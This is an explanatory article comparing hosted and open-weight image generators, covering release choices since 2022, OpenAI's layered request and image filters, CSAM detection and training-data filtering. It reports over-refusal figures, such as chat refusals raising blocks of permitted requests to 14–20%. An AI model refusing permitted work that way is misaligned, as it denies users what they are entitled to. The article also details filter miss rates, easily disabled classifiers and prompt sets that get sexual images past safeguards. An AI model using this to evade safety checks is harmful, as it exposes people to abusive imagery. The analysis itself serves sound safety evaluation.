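# Open-weight and API-gated image generators: how access affects content limits, experimentation and public knowledge of what they can do

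## Image generators and the ways they are released

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. These programs reached a wide public in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

Developers offer image generators in two main ways. A hosted model runs only on the company's servers, and people use it through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). The company can check each request and refuse it. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. People can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer has no technical means of stopping them. The choice between the two affects which pictures people can make, how far they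 can adapt the tool, who can study its faults, and what the public comes to believe about its abilities.

### How text becomes a picture

Most generators have three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the embedding, until a picture is left. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image to save computing, so they need a decoder to expand the result into pixels. According to a University of Virginia (2026) guide to current models, generation usually takes 20 to 50 steps, though some faster variants need only one to four.

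The diffusion model learns its job by practising on spoiled images. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, describe the method they used to build Imagen, a Google model. They took a captioned image $x$ and mixed it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $t$ marks how far the image has gone towards pure noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise in the mix. The model receives $z_t$ and the caption and estimates the original $x$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the real image. Google ran 2.5 million training steps, with 2,048 images in each. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and forms an image through repeated estimates.

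Left to itself, a model like this may follow the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is to have it estimate the noise twice at each step, once with the caption $c$ and once without, and to combine the two estimates:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = w\,\epsilon(z_t, c) + (1 - w)\,\epsilon(z_t)$$

When $w$ is 1, only the captioned estimate is used. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the caption makes. Saharia and colleagues found that raising $w$ made images match the text better but also made them garish and unnatural. They reduced this problem by limiting extreme pixel values at every step. They also found that a bigger text encoder improved the results much more than a bigger diffusion model did. Imagen generated an image 64 pixels square, without a compressed stage, and two further diffusion models enlarged it to 1,024 pixels square.

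Some newer generators build an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next word. The University of Virginia guide gives Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example. Others are built into a general chat model. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it published an addendum to the model's system card (a developer's own report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards). OpenAI (2025) describes the image generator in the addendum as embedded deep in the chat model's architecture, so that it can draw on all of the chat model's knowledge. The generator can also take images as input and put legible text into a picture.

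### What holding the weights allows

Training an image generator produces a file of numbers. Stable Diffusion was the model that made open-weight image generation popular. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, put its file at about 4.2 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a DVD. Each training image contributed only a few slight adjustments to numbers across the whole network.

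A person who has this file can keep the same version of the model for as long as they like. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new images to change what it produces. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the benefits of running a model locally. It also lists the drawbacks that outsiders have little or no ability to monitor such a model and that malicious users gain the same freedom as everyone else. Developers decide when to offer and withdraw hosted models. According to the University of Virginia guide, OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 3 for removal from the API in May 2026. The guide still recommended Stable Diffusion 1.5, a far older and cruder model, for people with modest hardware.

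People who are allowed to download a model may not be able to use it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, meaning what a developer makes available, from access, meaning whether people can use it. Access depends on money and hardware, on how much technical skill the software requires, and on whether the model suits the user's purpose. As an example of the hardware problem, they cite Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that needs at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Image models are much smaller. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. The far larger FLUX.2 dev needs about 64 gigabytes at full precision, but a compressed version needs only 18 to 20, which a high-end gaming card can provide. Being able to download an image generator therefore comes fairly close to being able to use it, which isn't true of the biggest language models.

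People with little technical skill can also use the models, through simple apps that others build on top of them. Solaiman and colleagues note that people have used deepfake apps of this kind to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, and that both the users and the victims have included minors.

### The range of access models

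*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. The table follows that order, with the downloadable level split in two, and gives an example image model for each.

| Access model | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and sample images only | Imagen, May 2022 | Read the paper and look at pictures the developer chose to publish |
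| Waitlist | DALL·E 2, spring 2022 | Send prompts, once invited |
| Hosted app | Midjourney | Send prompts through a website or the chat service Discord |
| API | GPT-Image-2.6 | Build the model into other software, while the developer still runs it |
| Restricted download | Stable Diffusion, 10–22 August 2022 | Run and alter the weights, if approved as a researcher |
| Open download | FLUX.2 dev | Run and alter the weights, under a licence that bars commercial use |
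| Open download with published training data | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Do all of this and also examine the images the model learned from |

The last row needs a qualification, because Solaiman reserves "fully open" for systems whose every component is public and gives only language models as examples. Stable Diffusion came close, because its training images came from a public collection assembled by the non-profit LAION. Within eight days of the model's release, Willison and the writer Andy Baio had examined 12 million of those images.

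Systems further down the table are easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder to control. The developer of a hosted model can track users, limit how much they generate and revoke their access. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded the model, and that person can also switch off safety controls such as content filters. Solaiman does not treat closed access as a guarantee of safety, since attackers can damage some systems just by querying them.

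A single scale does not separate who gets access from what they get. When OpenAI dropped the waitlist for DALL·E 2, more people could use it, but it remained a hosted model. Selecting users works reasonably well for a hosted service, where the company can close an account, but badly for a download, because one approved person can pass the file on. By Solaiman's account, Stability AI, the London start-up behind Stable Diffusion, had planned to widen access in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after it first offered a hosted version.

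### Three releases in 2022

Within five months in 2022, three developers with image generators of broadly similar ability made three different choices about who could use them. OpenAI went first, opening DALL·E 2 in April to a small group of artists, researchers and other trusted users. On 18 May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from real use and improve its safety system before letting more people in. Early users had made over 3 million images. Of those they downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% as possible violations of its content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged ones. These low numbers come from a hand-picked group that knew it was being tested, so they are weak evidence of how the general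 public would have used the model.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page likewise says that the company added users throughout the rollout as it gained confidence in its safeguards. It had removed the most explicit images from the training data, and its policy banned violent, adult and political content. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) says that the start of paid use that summer enabled the company to take on over a million users, which suggests that the cost of running the model had also limited the numbers. OpenAI ended the waitlist in September and attributed the decision to better filters and better detection of misuse. By then Stable Diffusion had been free to download for about a month, which the announcement does not mention.

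Google announced Imagen in May but did not let anyone outside the company use it. Visitors to the project's website could only choose from a menu of fixed phrases and see the matching pictures. The public had no other way to judge the model, which later figured in a bet about what image generators could do. According to the website, Google Research's *Imagen*, the team feared misuse if it released the code or a public demonstration. It also withheld the model because part of the training data came from LAION-400M, a dataset scraped from the web that the team knew contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and because early internal checks had found a bias towards lighter skin and a tendency to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes.

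Imagen was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. When Saharia and colleagues asked raters to pick the more realistic of a real photograph and an Imagen picture, the raters chose Imagen 39.5% of the time overall, and 43.9% after the researchers removed captions that mentioned people. (A score of 50% would mean raters could not tell the difference.) The team said it would look for a way to release models while balancing the value of outside auditing against the risks of unrestricted access. It thus accepted that secrecy had a drawback, since outsiders could not check the biases that Google gave as a reason for it.

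Stability AI, by contrast, offered the weights to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August, by ActuIA's count, and released them to everyone on 22 August. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company wrote of "democratizing image generation" and setting new standards for collaboration and reproducibility, and stressed that the model ran on consumer graphics cards. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the post that accompanied the download, it described an adjustable safety classifier and a licence with rules on use, and said it hoped everyone would use the model in an "ethical, moral, and legal manner".

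The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, made the argument more fully in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). He conceded that some people would behave badly, but said the technology was going to be everywhere in any case and that AI specialists who wanted to hold it back were paternalistic and "misguided in not trusting society". He said that hundreds of thousands of people would develop the model further, that this community would build countermeasures, and that the benefits would far outweigh the harms. A few months later, in the Weights & Biases interview *Emad Mostaque — Stable Diffusion, Stability AI, and What’s Next*, he answered "Probably not" to his own question of whether private companies should run the tools that let anyone be creative.

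The claim that the technology would spread anyway was plausible, although Stability AI was itself doing a good deal to spread it. The claim about outside developers soon gained support from creative uses. Within a week, Willison was describing a Photoshop plugin, instructions for running the model on a Mac laptop, and tools that turned a crude sketch into a finished scene. Mostaque also predicted that the same people would neutralise the harms, but he offered no evidence for this.

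Google and Stability AI both trained their models on images gathered by LAION. Google withheld its model because of what that data contained, while Stability AI filtered a later and larger LAION collection for attractive pictures and released the resulting model. Stability AI's hosted website, DreamStudio, restricted prompts for sexual or violent images. That same week, the company was preparing a downloadable version that would have no such restrictions, The Decoder reported.

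### Who offers what in late 2026

Both kinds of release have survived, and there are now many more models of each. OpenAI's figure of 4 billion images a week covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. It is up from 3 billion in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published two months earlier. In November 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported over 4 million images a day, so the daily rate has grown roughly 140-fold in four years. Nobody can produce a matching figure for open-weight models, because people run them on machines that don't report usage.

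OpenAI's main hosted rivals are Midjourney and Google, whose current model is Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image), according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. The highest-scoring image generators have been hosted models that users cannot download. For most of 2026, OpenAI and Google took turns at the top of Image Arena, a public leaderboard, until OpenAI's Images 2.0 opened a record lead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

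Open-weight generators have no single leader of that size. The University of Virginia guide ranked the FLUX family first in early 2026. FLUX comes from Black Forest Labs, a company founded by the original creators of Stable Diffusion. Several others come from China, including Qwen-Image, which Alibaba released with open weights in August 2025.

| Developer | Models | Access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images 2.6; GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst | Hosted app and API |
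| Google | Nano Banana 2 | Hosted |
| Midjourney | Midjourney | Hosted |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.2 pro and flex | API only |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.2 dev and klein 9B | Open weights, non-commercial licence |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.2 klein 4B | Open weights, commercial use allowed |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Open weights, company's own licence |
| Alibaba | Qwen-Image, Z-Image-Turbo | Open weights |
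| Meituan | LongCat-Image | Open weights |
| DeepSeek | Janus-Pro | Open weights |

Some developers have changed how they release image generators since 2022. Google has gone from showing samples to running one of the most prominent hosted services. The people who built Stable Diffusion now sell their highest-quality model, FLUX.2 pro, only through an API, but publish the weights of other FLUX.2 models. OpenAI does not release the weights of its image generators, but it has contributed to open models. When it announced the first DALL·E, it also open-sourced CLIP, a model that links text and images, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP as its text encoder.

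## How a hosted generator filters requests and images

A company that hosts an image generator can intervene at several points between a request and the finished image. OpenAI's system cards for its image generators describe its checks and how often they fail. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published on 8 September 2026, covers two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI has since added a card for Images 2.6, which covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

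### The checks on a single request

When a user uploads a photograph of a local councillor and asks ChatGPT to show her speaking at a rally, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy before anything reaches the image generator. The system refuses if it finds a violation. This check is better placed than later ones to act on what users say about their purpose. A picture of a councillor at a rally is harmless in itself, and if the user says he means to pass it off as a news photograph, nothing in the finished picture would reveal that intention. An early refusal also saves the computation needed to make an image.

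If the request gets through, another model checks everything that goes into the image generator, including the uploaded photograph. OpenAI calls this a safety reasoning model and has trained it to check both text and images against OpenAI's policies. This input filter can detect details missing from the text, such as that the person in the photograph is a child. The system also checks the photograph and the instruction together, because an ordinary portrait and an ordinary-sounding edit can combine to form a malicious request.

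A hosted generator also checks uploads for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the checks in place when the company launched image generation in GPT-4o. A tool called Safer, from the child-protection organisation Thorn, compared each upload with digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images. OpenAI rejected confirmed matches, banned the user and reported the match to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Hash matching finds only images that someone has already identified. To find new ones, OpenAI ran a classifier, a model that estimates whether an image belongs to a given category, on both uploads and generated images.

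The image generator can itself prevent harm by answering a bad request with a harmless picture. Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode" that can reason and search the web before it draws, and OpenAI trained it to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones. (Some hosted systems also reword the user's prompt before it reaches the generator.)

The safety reasoning model then checks the finished picture, and the user never sees it if the model finds a violation. This output filter can catch content that nobody asked for, or that a user described too indirectly for the earlier checks to recognise. It also has to check any text in the picture, since an innocent-looking poster may have a threat written on it. The filter can't tell what the picture is for, because an image of the councillor at her rally looks the same in a campaign leaflet as in a hoax.

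Images that pass all these checks carry two marks of origin. One is C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record attached to the image file that software can read automatically. It is easy to lose, because a screenshot does not copy it. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. It is part of the picture itself, so it can remain after the metadata is lost. In March 2025 OpenAI had C2PA metadata and an internal tool for recognising its own images. It added a watermark with Images 2.0 in April 2026, and by September it was using SynthID in ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

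Provenance marks do not block anything, but they can help a newspaper that is sent the councillor's picture as a news photograph, if someone there checks for them. OpenAI describes the combination of marks as more resilient than metadata alone, which is plausible, but its card gives no figures for how often either mark survives cropping, compression or deliberate removal.

Later review of accounts can catch patterns that don't show up in any single request, such as a user asking for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking diagram at a time. OpenAI describes this stage in detail only for biological misuse, where it uses automated systems and human reviewers, draws on the results of the image checks, and in some cases suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern. For other misuse, the Images 2.5 card mentions broader "offline monitoring" without explaining what it involves.

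Image generators can now draw detailed diagrams with legible instructions, which makes biology a safety concern. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test in which the company asked for infographics that might help a novice make substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be potentially useful. In response, OpenAI wrote a biology policy specifically for images and applied it to everything that goes into or comes out of the generator. It tested Images 2.5 differently, by having the model answer biology and cybersecurity questions with a picture that contained its working and a final answer. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either field, but the company kept the biological safeguards.

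### How often unsafe images get through

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 as a whole with prompts it wrote to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks. Each prompt could end in a safe picture, a block or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Blocked ÷ (blocked + shown) |
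|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93.4% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93.2% |

For Sunburst the calculation is:

$$\frac{21.9}{21.9 + 1.09} \approx 95\%$$

This figure only approximates the share of bad images that the filters catch, because a blocked prompt leaves no picture to judge. OpenAI wrote the prompts to produce unsafe pictures, but over three quarters of them gave safe ones, so some of the blocked prompts might have done so too. If a third of Sunburst's blocked prompts would have led to safe pictures, for example, its real catch rate would be about 93%.

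Unsafe images fell from 1.64% to 1.09%, but OpenAI reports that no change in the unsafe-image rate was statistically significant, either overall or within any policy area. The overall rise in safe images and the overall fall in blocking were significant. The data therefore better support the conclusion that the newer models answer more bad prompts with harmless images, leaving less for the filters to block.

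The uncertainty comes partly from small samples. OpenAI gives percentages for each policy area without the number of prompts, but the extremism figures fit a set of 39 prompts, in which the fall from 2.56% to zero would mean one fewer unsafe picture. The figures for sexual content fit a set of 193, in which Sunburst's fall from 2.07% to 0.52% would mean going from four unsafe pictures to one. The rate for violent and non-violent wrongdoing rose from 2.45% to 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, which could also be chance.

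Results vary far more between policy areas than between models. When prompts asked for sexual content, Sunburst produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 89.1%. With political prompts, it produced a safe picture 90.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 9.2%. OpenAI thus seems to rely on its filters much more for sexual content than for political content.

### What each filter adds

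OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in April measured the filters more accurately, because the company let the model generate an image for every prompt and checked the images afterwards. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The company then worked out which of the bad images its prompt check and its image check would each have stopped.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
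|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the prompt check alone | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

In standard mode, the prompt check and the image check both caught the same 469 of the 685 bad pictures. The image check caught another 129 that the prompt check missed, the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed, and 27 got past both. If OpenAI could keep only one check, the image check would be the better choice, but 87 bad pictures would get through instead of 27. The two checks also tend to miss the same pictures. If their failures were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both, somewhat fewer than the actual 27.

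Undetected bad pictures made up 0.84% of everything generated in thinking mode, against 0.87% in standard mode, even though the checks missed a larger share of the bad pictures in thinking mode (one in eight). OpenAI attributes this to the model's training, which led it to produce far fewer bad pictures. Those that remained were probably subtler, because the model had already turned the blatant requests into something harmless. A filter's catch rate is therefore a poor way to compare two systems unless their generators behave alike.

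Even results for the same model can be hard to compare. In April, OpenAI put undetected bad pictures from Images 2.0 at under 0.9% in both modes, but in September, when it used the same system as a baseline, it reported 1.64%. The two tests must have differed in prompts, grading or system configuration. Both also relied on an automated grader, which OpenAI acknowledges can make mistakes. If the filters and the grader both missed a bad picture, OpenAI would have counted it as safe.

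A filter's average detection rate can also hide differences in whom it protects. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as part of the measures in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and published its results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the tool's main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are realistic, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

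Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, because other makers of such classifiers release no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether their tools do better. The new classifier is a general tool for finding abuse images, and its results may not carry over to the filters in Images 2.6. Still, the Images 2.0 card gives the filters' results only as totals for each mode, and the Images 2.5 card breaks them down only by policy area. Neither card gives results by who is pictured, so a reader could not spot a similar gap in those filters.

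These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users see a forbidden picture, because OpenAI wrote the test prompts to cause trouble and most people are not trying to. Even so, very small failure rates matter when so many people use the generator. If, hypothetically, 1 picture in 100,000 were unsafe and missed by the filters, OpenAI's current 4 billion pictures a week would include 40,000 of them. The 4 billion figure is OpenAI's own count, and The Next Web noted that nobody had independently audited the earlier figure of 3 billion.

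### The cost of strictness

A company that hosts an image generator has to decide how suspicious a picture must look before the system blocks it. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper on an image-safety classifier from Google, describes this as a balance between recall, the share of unsafe pictures that the filter catches, and precision, the share of blocked pictures that are actually unsafe. Lowering the threshold for blocking raises recall but usually lowers precision. The paper criticises classifiers that only output "safe" or "unsafe", because applications can tolerate different amounts of risk and need to set their own thresholds.

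Precision is hard to achieve when bad requests are rare. Suppose, in another invented case, that 1 request in 1,000 breaks the rules, and the filter catches 96% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 960 and wrongly block 9,990. Real filters may do much better or worse, but the arithmetic helps explain why human reviewers confirmed only about 30% of the pictures that OpenAI's systems flagged in the early trial of DALL·E 2.

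Over-refusal means blocking a request that the provider's own policy allows. The Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards do not report it. For example, OpenAI reported how many of the 685 bad pictures in the April test its checks caught, but not how many of the 2,427 acceptable ones they would have blocked. OpenAI measured over-refusal for GPT-4o in March 2025, using three sets of prompts. It ran each set first with only the prompt and output filters, then with the chat model also able to refuse before image generation began. A perfect score in either column is 1.

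| Prompts | Safeguards | Not unsafe | Not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| From outside testers | Filters and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Machine-written attacks | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Machine-written attacks | Filters and chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic scenarios | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic scenarios | Filters and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

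On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals cut the rate of unsafe results modestly, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised over-refusal sharply, from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the realistic prompts, both effects were tiny, with over-refusal rising from 0.4% to 0.7%. The difference makes sense because the testers were deliberately probing the edges of the policy, and most people stay well away from them. Users whose legitimate work lies near those edges, such as war illustrators or political satirists, probably have an experience closer to the testers'. Unexpectedly, unsafe results were more common with the realistic prompts than with the hostile ones.

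The trade-off was steepest for violent, abusive and hateful imagery. Across 1,266 of the testers' prompts, chat refusals reduced unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, over-refusal rose much less, from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in art and fiction, and hateful symbols in critical or educational pictures, but tried to stop extremist propaganda and, in some contexts, graphic photorealistic gore. OpenAI acknowledged that harmful gore is difficult to distinguish from documentary images, and bullying from self-deprecating jokes. A chat model that refuses whenever a sensitive subject comes up will get many of these cases wrong.

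Some over-refusal is deliberate. At the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI did not let users edit photorealistic pictures of children, and it built a classifier to detect them. In a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children. But about one in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, and it correctly labelled only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, knowing that it might flag younger-looking adults, who would then be unable to edit their own portraits. Few people would object to that choice, given the harm that could follow from missing a child, but the same reasoning is less persuasive for blocking a cartoon of a politician.

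Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal depends on the policy in force at the time. OpenAI used technical measures to try to prevent the DALL·E models from generating any picture of a public figure, so blocking a cartoon of a president was correct under that policy. With GPT-4o, it began allowing pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out, citing satire, education and political speech among its reasons. Blocking a harmless cartoon of the same president would then be an over-refusal. At the same launch, OpenAI added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style. Those refusals would not have counted towards the over-refusal score, however reasonable the request, because the policy required them.

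OpenAI also doesn't score nude art, satire or LGBTQ subjects separately, so its scores can't show whether the filters block these more often than other permitted material. Outsiders can send such requests and count the refusals, but they have to decide which requests the policy allows, and OpenAI's public rules leave much open to interpretation.

In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that the API, on its low moderation setting, kept blocking a picture of two clothed presenters on an exercise programme, although ChatGPT always produced it. The error message gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", which means that the request had passed the earlier checks and the filter had blocked the finished picture. One complaint doesn't show how common mistaken blocks are, but if the developer's account is right, the same request can meet different limits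 in the app and the API.

Runway, which sells AI tools for making videos and images, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content out of its training data, whether it involves minors or adults. OpenAI says more loosely that it uses classifiers for Images 2.5 to "help prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive material in training, and gives sexual content involving a minor as an example. A model trained without sexual images should be less able to make them, even when a request filter fails. It may also be worse at drawing a nude for a life-drawing class, and an over-refusal score would not record this because the user would get a poor picture instead of a refusal.

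## What limits survive when the weights can be downloaded

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off the filters that come with it, and a licence restrains only people who choose to obey it or fear a lawsuit. Developers can also put limits into the weights, by leaving material out of the training data or altering the model after training. Those limits apply whatever software the user runs, and removing them takes further training.

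### Filters and licences

Stable Diffusion came with a safety classifier, which *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, describes as a CLIP-based filter that checks finished pictures for sexual content. Stability AI included it by default, but users could turn it off. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) call turning it off trivial, because the classifier is separate from the generator, which works perfectly well without it.

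A default filter still spares people from explicit pictures they didn't ask for, and a company that builds an app on the model can keep the filter on for its customers. But the filter doesn't stop a user who wants explicit pictures and has the model on their own machine.

Better filters have the same weakness. Alibaba's InGuard system works during generation. It reads the prompt's embedding, shifts risky requests towards harmless pictures, and checks the half-finished image so that it can stop generation early. On Alibaba's own benchmark, it achieved safety rates of 97.9% to 98.8% across five open-weight models. But InGuard doesn't change the models' weights, so anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter.

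Stability AI's Creative ML OpenRAIL-M licence allowed commercial use but prohibited some purposes, which Willison noted included breaking the law, generating false information, discriminating against people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence, and anyone who ran a service on the model had to make the licence available to users. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. That is surely right for an individual working at home, whom the developer cannot observe, but a company with a public product and a registered address has more reason to take a licence seriously.

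Black Forest Labs requires users of some of its downloadable models to maintain a safeguard as well as avoid making prohibited content. To download FLUX.2 dev from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, people must give their contact details and accept a non-commercial licence and a use policy, according to the company's *FLUX.2-dev* page. The licence for the smaller FLUX.2 klein 9B requires users either to run content filters or to review pictures for unlawful or infringing content before distributing them. The company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* give the same choice to businesses that pay to run the dev models on their own machines.

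The smallest FLUX.2 models, the 4B versions of klein, are an exception. The company released them under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that sets no rules about what people may create, so the models that run on the cheapest hardware have the fewest legal conditions.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) says the company watches for misuse after release and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses.

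### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The Stable Diffusion releases are a rough test of how much it helps to remove sexual images from training data. Stability AI trained the 1.x models, released between August and October 2022, on lightly filtered web images from a collection in which researchers later found child sexual abuse material. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released that November, it used LAION's classifier to remove adult images. The technical report for SDXL, released in July 2023, gave no details about sexual content in the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from what people did with the model that Stability AI had started including it again.

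Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivative models with a sexual-content tag on Civitai, a site where people share altered versions of image generators, and reported the ratio of these models to all other derivatives. The last column shows the approximate number of other derivatives, calculated by dividing the tagged count by that ratio.

| Generation | Adult images removed from training data | Derivatives tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other | Other derivatives (calculated) |
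|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Few | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Searches of Civitai for sexual pictures showed a similar pattern. Three search terms returned at least 179,000 results for 1.x and 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for 2.x.

Kamachee and colleagues read this as a strong association between filtering and reduced sexual use, while allowing that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed. The table supports a weaker conclusion about the filter. Sexual derivatives fell about 199-fold between 1.x and 2.x, but other derivatives fell about 81-fold:

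$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199, \qquad \frac{75{,}700}{930} \approx 81, \qquad \frac{199}{81} \approx 2.5$$

Most of the fall therefore came from people abandoning 2.x for all purposes, and only the remaining factor of about 2.5 is specific to sexual content. Sexual models made up about a third of the derivatives of 1.x and a sixth of those of 2.x.

The filter may have driven some people away. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users angry about 2.0, including one who wrote that it was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content" (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual material). If the people who wanted sexual images were also making many of the general-purpose tools, others would have had a reason to stay with 1.x too. But another user complained that 2.0 was also poor at celebrities and artists, and Stability AI had changed the text encoder at the same time.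 The counts don't separate the filter's effect from that of the other changes.

A direct test of the models shows a much smaller difference. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 three published sets of prompts designed to get sexual images past safeguards. They generated five images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one was unsafe. The success rate fell from 40% with version 1.4 to 32% with version 2.1 on one set, from 47% to 15% on another, and from 85% to 21% on the third. The filtered model was clearly harder to misuse, but it could still produce sexual images, and the difference is far too small to account for a 199-fold fall in derivatives.

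The Civitai counts do not show that the filter reduced the total number of sexual images people made. Anyone who disliked 2.x could keep using 1.x, because Stability AI could not withdraw the downloaded weights, and many users later moved to SDXL. The tag also covers legal pictures of imaginary adults, so it is only an indirect measure of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

A developer's statement that it filtered its training data, without details, is weak evidence of safety. Alibaba's technical report for Wan 2.1, an open-weight video generator, has one sentence about filtering the data with an NSFW score. Yet when Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for ten open video models, the Wan 2.x family accounted for 40% of the results in sexual forums and 16% in general ones. They asked Alibaba how it had filtered the data and received no reply.

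### Keeping children out of the training data

Image generators can combine things they have learned separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on sexual pictures of adults might therefore produce CSAM, even if its training data contained none. For this reason Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations.

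Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images. The best one combined a model that used both the image and its caption with a long list of words for children. It found 93.9% of the images that showed a child but wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not. If 7% of the images in a collection of billions showed children, millions of those images would remain after filtering.

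The team then trained image generators from scratch, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1.x and two public datasets of 2.3 million and 34 million images. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered images. They could not legally or ethically try to make CSAM, so they tried to make pictures of a child wearing glasses, which also combine a child with a second concept. Human raters judged whether the attempts had worked.

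Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts $n$ a person would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a share $r$ of attempts succeed, $n$ is the smallest number for which

$$1 - (1 - r)^n \geq 0.95$$

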